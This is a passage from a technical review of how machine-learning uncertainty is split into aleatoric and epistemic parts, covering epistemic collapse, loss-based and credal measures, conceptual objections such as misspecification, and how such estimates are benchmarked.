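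With N predictions, the limit has N − 1 certain predictions and one uncertain one, so the aleatoric entropy is h(s)/N. Since h(s) is at most log 2, impossible pairs have an aleatoric entropy of at most log(2)/N, which is 0.347 for two predictions and 0.069 for ten. When total uncertainty is close to zero, the aleatoric part must still be larger than the epistemic part. For ten predictions and two classes, this happens when the average prediction gives one class a probability above about 97.8%.

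Christensen and colleagues prove the limit for two classes. Suppose two of the predictions are uncertain. Making the more extreme one slightly more extreme, and moving the other by the same amount in the opposite direction, leaves the average and the total uncertainty unchanged but lowers the sum of the two entropies, because entropy is concave. For a given total, the aleatoric entropy is therefore lowest when at most one prediction is uncertain. For more than two classes, Christensen and colleagues conjecture that this prediction divides its probability between only two classes. Simulations support the conjecture, but it has not yet been proved.

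They then trained EfficientNet image classifiers with 4 to 41 million weights on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, leaving out three classes as unfamiliar inputs. Larger networks were more accurate and detected the unfamiliar classes better, but both uncertainty estimates fell, and the epistemic share dropped to about 20% for the largest networks. Aleatoric uncertainty often detected the unfamiliar classes better than epistemic uncertainty did. Larger networks also made more confident predictions, which lie near the limit, where the aleatoric part has to be larger. The limit may also contribute to the strong correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues measured between the two estimates.

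Using more networks raised the epistemic share, partly because small samples underestimate mutual information. If Q is split evenly between a certain yes and a certain no, two sampled predictions agree half the time, so the estimate averages 0.347 nats when the true value is 0.693. With five predictions it averages 0.577. Christensen and colleagues reduced this bias with the jackknife, which recalculates the estimate with each prediction left out in turn. After the correction, the average epistemic estimate barely changed with the number of networks, except when there were fewer networks than classes. So the increase before correction came largely from better sampling of the same disagreement.

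### Epistemic collapse

Epistemic collapse is the shrinking of estimated epistemic uncertainty as networks grow, even though the data remain limited. Fellaji and Pennerath observed it repeatedly in Bayesian networks and warned that it interferes with detecting unfamiliar inputs (*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, 2024). Kirsch reproduced part of their work and reported that detection became much worse with larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 but not with those trained on MNIST. Fellaji and Pennerath left the cause open. The limit on finite samples can explain why the epistemic share is low when predictions are confident, but not why larger networks agree more.

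Kirsch's explanation begins with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose each single network predicts 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chances. The mutual information is 0.368 nats. If each member is instead the average of two such networks, it is 0.184, and for averages of ten it is about 0.03. The averages agree more and more, although nobody has added any data. The chain rule for mutual information shows where the disagreement has gone:

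disagreement between all networks = disagreement between groups + disagreement within groups

Larger groups move disagreement from the first term to the second, where comparing group averages can't detect it. Kirsch showed this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, the mutual information on pictures of house numbers collapsed, and the AUROC for detecting them slowly fell. The same thing happened on a curve with only four training points, even far from those points.

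The hypothesis is that a large network does this averaging internally, since its layers add up the outputs of many units. To look for hidden ensembles, Kirsch took one wide network trained on MNIST and learned ten masks, each keeping some of its weights. The ten resulting sub-networks had nearly as much mutual information as a real ensemble. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the training procedure rewarded the masks for being different and may have created some of the disagreement. The extracted ensemble's entropy was also worse than the original network's at detecting unfamiliar images.

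In a second test, Kirsch removed the final averaging step from pretrained image classifiers and treated the predictions for different parts of a photograph as an ensemble. For the ResNet models, rejecting images on which the parts disagreed usually gave better accuracy than rejecting by ordinary entropy, but calibration was worse. Here too, the parts may disagree for another reason, such as one showing a dog and another only grass. Kirsch says only that the results are consistent with internal averaging.

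The scores can still rank inputs usefully after collapse. In Kirsch's MNIST networks, mutual information fell as the networks got wider, but detection of unfamiliar images improved slightly. The size of the estimate is harder to defend. The groups in the ensemble of ensembles agree because averaging removes the effects of the random seed, and all of them may still be wrong where they have no data.

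### Variance for each class

Sale and colleagues apply the variance decomposition to each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The epistemic part for class k is then Var(pₖ), and summing over the classes gives overall values. Suppose one network assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to three diseases, and another assigns 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The epistemic variances are 0, 0.1225 and 0.1225, so the networks disagree only about the second and third diseases. A single mutual information value would not show which diseases they disagree about. Sale and colleagues give a similar example from body scans, in which an ensemble was fairly sure about melanoma but uncertain about lung cancer and lymphoma. They suggest asking an expert to label more images of those two classes. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) allows the classes to be weighted differently in the sum when some mistakes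 are more serious than others.

Variance does not change when Q shifts without changing shape, so it avoids one of the complaints about mutual information. But the uniform distribution still does not score highest, because its epistemic variance is 0.083 and the split's is 0.25. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the label-wise version avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues found.

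A finite number of samples also limits the epistemic share when uncertainty is measured by variance. If two predictions average 0.9, their epistemic variance is at most 0.01 out of a total of 0.09. That is 11%, lower than the 23% limit for entropy.

In practice, the choice between variance and entropy seems to matter little for ranking inputs. Ensembles trained on pictures of clothing detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.882 using variance and 0.895 using mutual information. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the figures were 0.761 and 0.760. The label-wise version's main benefit is extra detail about individual classes.

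### Measures built from a loss

Entropy and variance are two cases of a general method that starts from a loss function. Let L(p) be the lowest expected loss that someone who knows the true probabilities p can achieve. Total uncertainty is L(m), the lowest expected loss for someone who knows only Q, whose mean is m. The aleatoric part is the average of L(p) over Q, and the epistemic part is the remainder, which is the expected extra loss from not knowing p. This method gives the entropy decomposition for logarithmic loss and the variance decomposition for squared error.

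The choice of loss can greatly change the measured epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the best answer is the likelier outcome. If the probability of "yes" is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9, the best answer is "yes" either way, and the epistemic part is zero. If it is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the epistemic part is 0.4, because knowing the true probability would often change the answer. This measure suits a user who only has to pick an answer, but not one who needs accurate probabilities.

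Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that the properties proposed by Wimmer and colleagues are really requirements on the loss. Mutual information changes when Q moves because logarithmic loss penalizes a difference of 0.04 more near 0 or 1 than near 0.5, while squared error penalizes it equally everywhere. On this view, the two measures don't contradict each other, and one should choose the loss first.

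Alamri and colleagues derive the measures by reversing the usual roles of the network and the truth. They draw outcomes from each network's predictions and compute the loss that the true probabilities would have on them. With logarithmic loss, the average is

bias + mutual information + average entropy

where the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average prediction to the true probabilities. For a fair coin, two ensembles compare as follows:

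| Members' predictions | Bias (nats) | Epistemic (nats) | Aleatoric (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| All 0.9 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.325 |

When all the members make the same mistake, the mistake appears only in the bias, which nobody can compute without knowing the truth. Jiménez and colleagues count this bias as epistemic uncertainty that current methods miss. Alamri and colleagues treat the bias as a separate comparison with reality, so they expect the epistemic estimate to exclude it.

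A related approach starts from the ordinary expected loss and replaces the unknown true probabilities with estimates. Alamri and colleagues attribute it to Kotelevskii, Kondratyev and colleagues, in *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2025), and to later work by Fishkov and colleagues. The estimate can be a single member's prediction or an average, and it can take either place in the divergence, so one loss yields several epistemic measures. For an even split between 0.9 and 0.1:

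- The divergence from each member to the average is 0.368 nats, the usual mutual information.
- The divergence from the average to each member is 0.511.
- The divergence between two randomly drawn members is 0.879.

The last two are infinite for the split between a certain yes and a certain no. Alamri and colleagues object that generating every combination does not show a user which one to choose. Their derivation gives one answer for each loss, but it depends on accepting the reversed roles.

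### Credal sets

Wimmer and colleagues also consider replacing second-order distributions with credal sets. A credal set contains the probability distributions that the learner considers possible, without weighting them. For a yes-or-no outcome, it can be an interval of probabilities. Complete ignorance is the interval from 0 to 1, and a coin known to be fair is the single point 0.5. Someone who knows that every bias is equally common can still use a uniform distribution over biases, so this knowledge is no longer represented in the same way as ignorance.

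One can then report a range for the noise instead of an average. For probabilities from 0.45 to 0.85, the entropy lies between 0.423 and 0.693 nats. If we take the highest entropy as the total uncertainty and the lowest as the aleatoric part, the epistemic part is the difference, 0.270. Under complete ignorance, the epistemic part reaches its maximum of 0.693, as Wimmer and colleagues wanted.

Some of the other difficulties remain. The interval from 0.3 to 0.7 is as wide as the one from 0.45 to 0.85, but its epistemic part is only 0.082, so this measure changes with location far more than mutual information does. If the set also includes everything between its members, a learner who knows that the probability is either 0 or 1 gets the same interval as one who knows nothing. There are other measures for credal sets, including one by Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker in which the epistemic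 part can be twice as large as the aleatoric part. However, Wimmer and colleagues warn that separating the two kinds of uncertainty is not necessarily simpler with sets.

The lack of weights in a credal set is also a practical problem for ensembles. If nine networks predict 0.9 and one predicts 0.1, the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and the epistemic part is 0.368 nats, the same as if five networks predicted each value, whereas mutual information rises from 0.146 nats with one network at 0.1 to 0.368 nats with five. A developer who builds a credal set from an ensemble therefore has to decide when to leave out an outlier, and the epistemic estimate depends on that decision.

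## Whether the distinction itself is well defined

A better formula helps only if there is a clear boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers doubted that such a boundary exists before machine-learning researchers did. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatoric if the modeller sees none. By that criterion, an uncertainty can change from aleatoric to epistemic when a new sensor becomes available.

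### How noise depends on the variables and the model

A coin toss is the standard example of randomness, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Suppose a camera records how the coin leaves the hand:

| Information about the launch | Average entropy of the best prediction (nats) |
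|---|---|
| None | 0.693 |
| A rough measurement that predicts the right side 90% of the time | 0.325 |
| An exact measurement that determines the result | 0 |

Without the camera, all 0.693 nats count as noise. The rough measurement removes 0.368 nats, the same amount as the epistemic part for network B in the first worked example. The figures match because both are the mutual information between the outcome and something unknown. For network B the unknown is the coin's bias, which the network is meant to learn, while here it is the launch, which the model leaves out.

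The choice of model matters in the same way. Haußmann and colleagues note that a richer model that includes hidden variables can account for variation that looked like noise. For instance, if a model of a shop's daily sales leaves out the weekday, the Saturday rush looks like noise.

The uncertainty about a coin toss given no information and the uncertainty given a camera recording are different quantities, each with a definite value. The modeller still has to choose which one to use. If a camera is available but switched off, the uncertainty is irreducible given the current input but reducible in practice, just as a chatbot can reduce its uncertainty by asking a follow-up question. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen conclude that modellers label uncertainties as reducible or irreducible to tell others which ones they intend to reduce.

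Even with fixed variables, a model has to learn the noise level. *Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty in Reliability Analysis* gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from historical records, so their description of the randomness is itself uncertain and improves with more data.

### Definitions that conflict

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, list nine schools of thought about the two terms. Four of them define epistemic uncertainty, and the table adds the common informal definition in the last row:

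| Definition of epistemic uncertainty | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| How many models still fit the data | Wimmer and colleagues' requirement that a uniform belief score highest |
| How much those models disagree about the outcome | Mutual information |
| How far the input is from the training data | DDU |
| What remains after subtracting the noise from the total | DEUP |
| What more data would remove | Active learning |

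A straight-line fit shows how two of these can give opposite answers. Suppose the training set has 50 outcomes at x = −1 and 50 at x = 1, all with a noise variance of 1. The variance of the fitted line at x, over repeated training sets, is

(1 + x²) / 100

Disagreement among the plausible lines is 0.02 at the training inputs and 0.01 at x = 0, in the middle of the gap, where there are no data. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore lowest at x = 0 when measured by disagreement, but higher there than at the training inputs when measured by distance from the data. If the true relationship is a straight line, disagreement is the better guide, because the points on both sides fix the middle. If the curve might bend inside the gap, distance reflects uncertainty that disagreement among the fitted lines misses.

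Kirchhof and colleagues find a similar conflict when belief is split evenly between two models of a coin, one in which it always lands heads and one in which it always lands tails. This belief has the highest possible mutual information, but its epistemic uncertainty is close to the minimum when measured by the number of models remaining, which is only two. A density score depends on how many training inputs lie nearby.

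Gruber and colleagues found that the two kinds of uncertainty don't add up in the prediction interval of even a simple linear model. One reason is that an interval's width depends on the square root of the variance. If the noise variance is 9 and the estimation variance is 16, the total variance is 25. The standard deviations are 3 and 4, but the total standard deviation is 5, not 7. This is a problem for dividing an interval into two parts, but it doesn't affect the variance decomposition.

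### More than two quantities

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace much of the confusion to the use of two words for more than two quantities. In their reading, Kendall and Gal and related early work use "aleatoric" for:

- the randomness of the process that generates the training data,
- the randomness of the process that generates the test data,
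- the average entropy of the current model's sampled predictions, and
- the entropy that the model's prediction would still have after unlimited data.

"Epistemic" is likewise used for the uncertainty about the weights, for the mutual information, and for the amount by which unlimited data would actually reduce the entropy of the prediction.

The entropy of the data can differ greatly from the uncertainty about the quantity being predicted. If the task is to estimate a fair coin's bias from its tosses, the entropy of the data grows with every toss, reaching 693 nats after 1,000 tosses, while the uncertainty about the bias can shrink towards zero.

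The difference between mutual information and the actual reduction matters more for the methods in use. Take again someone who considers every bias equally likely, for whom the usual formula gives an epistemic part of 0.193 nats out of 0.693. What unlimited tosses would really do depends on the coin:

| True probability of heads | Entropy after unlimited tosses (nats) | Actual reduction (nats) | Mutual information now (nats) |
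|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.193 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 |

The formula is right on average if biases really are spread evenly, but wrong for most individual coins. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore describe mutual information as an estimate of the reducible uncertainty. The actual reduction can be negative. For example, if someone starts out 90% sure of heads and then learns that the coin is fair, the entropy of their prediction rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats.

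The 2025 conference version of *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* offers an alternative that starts from a decision. It measures uncertainty as the lowest expected loss, as the loss-based measures do, and the reducible part is the expected fall in that uncertainty as new data arrive:

reducible = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after unlimited new data

Model uncertainty can be defined by comparing a network's prediction before new data with its prediction after. The definition must specify the loss, the method that turns data into predictions, and the policy for collecting data to give a definite value. It does not require a weight posterior or even a second-order prediction, so it applies to an ordinary network that outputs one list of probabilities.

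Because nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the expected reduction in predictive entropy from a realistic amount of new data. For someone who rightly considers every bias of a coin equally likely, the expected reduction is 0.057 nats after one toss, 0.155 after ten and 0.193 as the number of tosses approaches infinity. For a real network, the estimate requires simulating new data from the current model and approximating how training would respond, and both steps can introduce large errors. Specifying the amount of data makes the quantity precise but no easier to estimate.

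Mutual information is useful despite its errors, partly because it is better at short-term estimates. In simple simulations with exact Bayesian updates, it estimated the long-run reduction in predictive entropy poorly but was better at estimating how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters. Active learning usually looks only a few labels ahead, so mutual information selected better training data than total entropy did, even in setups where total entropy estimated the long-run reduction more accurately.

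### Epistemic uncertainty that more data cannot reduce

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty are incompatible. One defines it as mutual information, and the other as the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data.

One example is enough for the proof. Suppose a fair coin is on a table and another coin, which has either two heads or two tails with equal probability, is in a closed box. All the training data are tosses of the coin on the table, and the task is to predict a toss of the one in the box.

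1. Before any training, the prediction is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is log 2, or 0.693 nats.
2. Anyone who knew which coin was in the box would know the result. The average entropy given that knowledge is zero, so the aleatoric part is zero and the mutual information is the whole 0.693 nats.
3. Tosses of the table coin are independent of what is in the box. After a million of them, the mutual information is still 0.693 nats.
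4. One toss of the boxed coin reduces it to zero.

All of the uncertainty is epistemic under the mutual-information definition, but none of it is under the more-data definition, so it would have to be aleatoric. But the aleatoric part is zero, and a single observation can remove the uncertainty, so no classification into two kinds can satisfy both definitions.

Young instead proposes three kinds of uncertainty: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. In a noisier version of the example, where the boxed coin lands on its favoured side 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.368 nats after any number of table tosses. One toss of the boxed coin lowers the expected mutual information to 0.146 nats, and ten tosses lower it to at most 0.006 nats.

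The result does not require a completely uninformative source. If one training toss in 100,000 comes from the boxed coin, unlimited data will eventually reveal that coin's bias, but after 10,000 tosses the expected mutual information is still about 0.35 nats. In practice, having only a few examples of some kind can be almost as unhelpful as having none.

More data can also increase epistemic uncertainty. Young shows that an observation reduces the mutual information by the amount it reveals about the hidden cause, minus the amount it would reveal about that cause to someone who already knew the outcome being predicted. Suppose two fair coins have landed, and the task is to predict the second, with the first as the hidden cause. Knowing the first wouldn't help predict the second, so the mutual information is zero. Then someone reports that the coins match. The second coin is just as uncertain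 as before, but knowing the first would now determine it, so all 0.693 nats of uncertainty have moved from the aleatoric part to the epistemic part.

Young also trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version of the boxed-coin problem. The true mutual information was 0.368 nats throughout, but the ensembles' estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because every member had learned the correct average prediction, 0.5, and so they agreed. This happens when networks train across many boxes, where 0.5 is the best answer. Networks that fit one small dataset have the opposite problem, since their disagreement away from the data depends on the size of the random starting weights.

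One objection to the proof is that few researchers mean the more-data definition literally. They mean that some kind of data could in principle reduce the uncertainty, and on that reading the contradiction disappears. Young accepts this but replies that common practice relies on the literal definition, for example when researchers validate an estimate by checking that it shrinks as the training set grows. The reply is fair for that test and for systems that respond to high epistemic uncertainty by drawing more examples from the usual source. It is weaker for a learner that can request a label for the uncertain input itself, because in the example that one label resolves all the uncertainty.

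The framework of Bickford Smith and colleagues already allows for the result. The reducible uncertainty is zero if the policy is to toss the table coin and 0.693 nats if the policy is to open the box.

### Where misspecification belongs

A model is misspecified if no setting of its weights gives the true outcome probabilities. Suppose the inputs −1, 0 and 1 are equally common, the true mean is 3x², and the noise variance is 1. The best straight line is flat at 2. At x = 0 it is 2 too high, so even with unlimited data the expected squared error there is 1 + 2² = 5. Researchers divide this 5 in different ways:

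| Approach | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric means the error of the best model in the class | 5 | 0 | – |
| Aleatoric means the true noise at the input | 1 | 4 | – |
| Misspecification is a third category | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Kirchhof and colleagues find support for the first two in the literature. If epistemic uncertainty must vanish with unlimited data, the 4 has to be aleatoric. But a curved model would remove it, which is why Hüllermeier and Waegeman count the choice of model as a source of epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues agree, and also count the bias that finite data and regularisation cause even when the model class contains the truth. Alamri and colleagues exclude all bias from both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

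In *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, Kato, Tax and Loog (2022) observe that most work ignores misspecification, either by assuming that the model class contains the true model or by leaving the misspecification error out of the uncertainty estimate. They ask researchers to agree on one convention, because otherwise nobody can compare estimates of epistemic uncertainty between papers.

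A simple example shows what can happen when an estimate leaves out misspecification. A road splits in two, and a network with a Gaussian output predicts which way a car should go. If the lanes are 3 metres to the left and 3 metres to the right, and drivers choose each equally often, the best Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 9. With more data, the network estimates these numbers more precisely and ensemble members would give nearly the same values, so the epistemic variance approaches zero. The total variance is correct, but the path predicted as most likely runs between the lanes, where nobody drives.

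Treating misspecification as a separate category seems the most useful convention for developers, since each part then has its own remedy. In the straight-line example, more data would not help but a more flexible model would. The drawback is that misspecification can't be measured from the model alone. Developers can estimate the squared misfit from held-out errors, as in DEUP, but only with a separate estimate of the noise, which they can get from repeated labels.

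### What a precise statement can settle

The distinction can be exact without being a fact about the world. Once a developer has stated the inputs, the learning method, the loss and the source of new data, the reducible part of the uncertainty has a definite value, even if nobody can compute it. For example, if an app has no data on how a fair coin was launched, it is correct to treat the toss as 0.693 nats of noise. Defining the distinction this way answers the objection about variables and models, and also Young's, because the developer has to state the source of new data. It also determines where misspecification belongs.

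Any division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts has to specify the predictor in use. Alamri and colleagues compare deploying a single member of an ensemble with deploying the average of all its members. Suppose half the members predict a probability of 0.9 and half predict 0.1. The total uncertainty is 0.693 nats in both cases, and 0.368 nats of it come from disagreement between members. If a developer will deploy one member without knowing which, this disagreement is uncertainty about the choice of model and counts as epistemic. If the developer deploys the average, which predicts 0.5, the choice is no longer uncertain. The same 0.368 nats are then part of the entropy of the averaged prediction, which Alamri and colleagues count as aleatoric.

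Noise and model uncertainty can be distinguished without assuming that physical chance exists. *It's all in your head* (2026) follows the statistician Bruno de Finetti, for whom every probability is a degree of belief. By de Finetti's theorem, someone who thinks the order of a coin's tosses carries no information, however long the sequence, must reason as if the coin had an unknown bias and the tosses were independent given that bias. More tosses would reveal the bias but would not make the next toss certain. The distinction therefore comes from the person's beliefs and the kind of observation, even if physics determines every toss.

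A distinction of this kind can still guide decisions. A clinic that is unsure about a scan might label more scans, order a blood test or borrow data from another hospital. It can't rank these options using a single epistemic number, but it can estimate how much each would reduce its uncertainty and weigh that against the cost. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty may take considerable work. Guidelines for assessing earthquake hazards require it, and the National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty* estimates that much or most of the effort in a study that follows them would go into handling uncertainty.

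Alamri and colleagues cite a stronger defence from 2026, in which Sale, Kotelevskii and others argue that the distinction is indispensable and that the difficulties come from the mathematical frameworks in current use. This is plausible for the conflict between definitions, since most of them measure something real and cause trouble only when they share a name. It is less convincing as a defence of current estimates, because stating a question precisely, as in the boxed coin example, does not make an ensemble's answer correct.

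Neither noise nor model uncertainty covers doubt about how the problem itself was stated. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary between the two as a decision about where to stop refining a model, and adds a third category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the variables, categories and model class are adequate. If the clinic's labels allow only "disease" and "no disease" but the scans show two different diseases, both uncertainty estimates can be small and correct even though the doctors are asking the wrong question.

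## How the estimates are tested

An ordinary test set can show whether a network's probabilities are right on average, but not whether the network has correctly separated noise from model uncertainty. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, depends on how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, and nobody knows the true probabilities for a real photograph or patient. Most researchers therefore test the estimates on tasks that good estimates should help with. Others change the data in a known way and check which estimate changes, and a few generate the data so that they know the true probabilities.

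### Proxy tasks for the epistemic part

The usual tasks are OOD detection, active learning and rejecting predictions that are likely to be wrong. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi and colleagues compared nineteen methods on several of these tasks. For OOD detection, they tested eighteen of them on ImageNet photographs with mild corruptions such as blur and noise. A Mahalanobis detector did best, but it had been trained on corruptions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared at the next strength up. DDU, which also measures distance in feature space, did worst, with an AUROC of 0.675. The corruptions reduced accuracy by 27%, so networks still classified more than half of these images correctly, but flagging those images still improves a method's score.

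Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that choosing different images would not fully solve the problem. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known classes fits an input, whereas out-of-distribution detection is meant to determine whether the input came from a different source. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats, and a Mahalanobis score on its features separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Familiar images can also produce high uncertainty. When the familiar images were limited to ImageNet photographs that fit several classes, label uncertainty separated them from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of about 0.6.

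Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, although estimating it separately is supposed to solve the problem of ambiguous images. With unlimited data, a model's weights are fully determined and its epistemic uncertainty falls to zero, but unfamiliar inputs remain. In their experiment, a last-layer Laplace approximation got worse at detecting these inputs as the training set grew.

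The experiment depends on the model, because a layer with finitely many weights can become certain about inputs that its data give no information about. In Young's boxed-coin example, tossing the other coin never reduces the true epistemic uncertainty. But certainty far from the data can be justified when the model is correct. If the earlier straight-line fit had half a million outcomes at x = −1 and as many at x = 1, and the learner knew that the truth was a straight line, the variance of the fitted line at x = 10 would be only about 0.0001. The learner would be right to be almost certain about the mean there, even though the input is far outside the training data.

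### Which score would win each task

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, compare the tasks by working out the best possible score for each one. They define the epistemic part as regret, the avoidable part of the model's expected loss, which DEUP also estimates under the name of excess risk. The best scores are:

- For OOD detection, the density of the unfamiliar inputs at that point divided by the density of the familiar ones. The labels play no part in it.
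- For active learning with one new label, the expected fall in the model's average error after retraining.
- For rejecting likely errors, the noise plus the regret.
- For rejecting avoidable errors, the regret alone.

Regret can rank inputs differently from the best score for active learning, because regret is measured on a single input, while active learning aims to lower the average error over all inputs. Suppose a model has a regret of 0.20 on a rare kind of scan that makes up 1% of cases and 0.05 on a common kind that makes up 60%. A perfect estimate of regret would choose the rare scan to label. But if one label halves the regret for its own kind, labelling a rare scan lowers the average error by 0.001 and labelling a common one lowers it by 0.015.

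Paplhám and colleagues then ranked fourteen methods by their performance on each task. They used images with several human labels each, so that the label frequencies could stand in for the true probabilities. The table shows how well the ranking by regret agrees with the other rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Images | OOD detection | Active learning | Rejecting likely errors |
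|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 near, 0.04 far | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Specialist collections such as plankton and trees, median | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| Faces labelled by apparent age | 0.64 near, 0.47 far | −0.08 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10H, two training runs gave regret rankings that correlated at 0.93, so chance does not explain the disagreement there. A method's success at OOD detection or active learning is therefore usually poor evidence of how well it estimates regret.

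Another test used the true regret to choose images for labelling. On the specialist collections, this typically did slightly worse than random choice when networks were trained on the full label frequencies, and about 4% worse when they were trained on one label per image. On the faces, it beat random choice by 3% to 8%, but ordinary scores such as the entropy of the prediction generally did even better.

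Results from rejecting likely errors agree much more closely with regret, mostly because of the data. Where a network does badly mainly on ambiguous images, noise and regret rank the images in nearly the same order, so a score that works well for one also works well for the other. The agreement weakened when networks trained on the full label frequencies, because noise then made up more of their remaining error. On one collection of tree photographs, the agreement fell to 0.25.

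A user may care about both kinds of error. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score is then

(1 − λ) × noise + λ × regret

where λ lies between ½ and 1 and depends on how much of each the user will tolerate. Suppose one input has a noise of 0.5 and a regret of 0.05, and another has 0.1 and 0.2. At λ = ½ the user should reject the noisy input first, but above λ = 0.73 the other one. A method that estimates both parts correctly can therefore serve every such user by changing one weight. On the two collections where noise and regret differed most, combining a method's two estimates reduced the distance from the best possible results by only 4% and 9%, compared with using its better single estimate.

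These references also have errors. When half of 50 annotators choose a label, the standard error of that frequency is 0.07, and the specialist collections have fewer labels per image.

### Annotator disagreement and prediction errors

The most common test of an aleatoric estimate is whether it is high on images that people label differently. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* found that nearly every method's uncertainty estimate had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with the entropy of the human labels on ImageNet. A correlation of 1 is impossible because many images have exactly the same entropy, and the highest achievable correlation is unknown. The Mahalanobis score was uncorrelated with disagreement, which is desirable in a score meant only to detect unfamiliar images.

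Some papers check the epistemic and aleatoric estimates against different targets. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents a text classifier that first predicts concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. The disagreement among five prediction heads gives the epistemic estimate, and a separate head gives the aleatoric estimate. On restaurant reviews, the epistemic estimate correlated with prediction errors at 0.25, compared with 0.20 for a deep ensemble. The aleatoric estimate correlated with how often annotators marked a concept as unknown at 0.74, compared with 0.35 for the ensemble.

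The second result mainly shows that a network can learn to predict human disagreement, because the aleatoric head was trained on examples of it. The first result does not show that the score measures epistemic uncertainty, because noise also causes errors. Suppose a network outputs the exact probability of heads for every coin in a collection, where half the coins are fair and half land heads 90% of the time. The network has no epistemic uncertainty, but its predictions are wrong for 50% of fair coin tosses and 10% of the others, so the noise level predicts its errors with an AUROC of 0.74. Error prediction also barely distinguishes between methods. On ImageNet, most methods that Mucsányi and colleagues tested had an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary network's. Evidential heads did better, but their classifiers were less accurate, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers required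 similar accuracy.

### Correlation between the two estimates

The best-known result of *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* came from comparing each method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which should not always rise and fall together if they measure different things. Twelve of the nineteen methods output a second-order distribution, to which the entropy decomposition applies. The rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that no existing approach separates the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

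Some correlation between estimates of noise and model uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are less common in ImageNet and networks therefore learn less about them. This effect accounts for an estimated correlation of at most 0.45. Two scores from different methods can be much less related. Pairing the Mahalanobis score with an ordinary network's uncertainty gave a correlation of 0.15.

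However, the amount of unavoidable correlation depends on the data and the network. Paplhám and colleagues found that noise and regret themselves correlated at 0.87 on CIFAR-10H, whose images are the CIFAR-10 test set, so estimates that correlate at 0.88 on such images could be accurate. The correlation between two estimates is informative only when compared with the correlation between the quantities they are meant to measure.

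### Changing the noise or the amount of data

A more direct test changes one kind of uncertainty and checks that only the matching estimate changes. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions. Consistency means that each estimate follows its own kind of uncertainty, and orthogonality means that it does not follow the other kind. Consistency alone is not enough, because a method could report its total uncertainty as both estimates, and each would still rise with its own kind.

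They run two experiments. In one, they retrain the network on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic part. In the other, they shuffle between 0% and 100% of the training labels, which should change mainly the aleatoric part. The accuracy lost in each experiment stands in for the uncertainty it adds. Their Uncertainty Disentanglement Error (UDE) combines four correlations with that loss of accuracy:

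UDE = ¼ (|r(aleatoric, noise) − 1| + |r(epistemic, data) − 1| + |r(aleatoric, data)| + |r(epistemic, noise)|)

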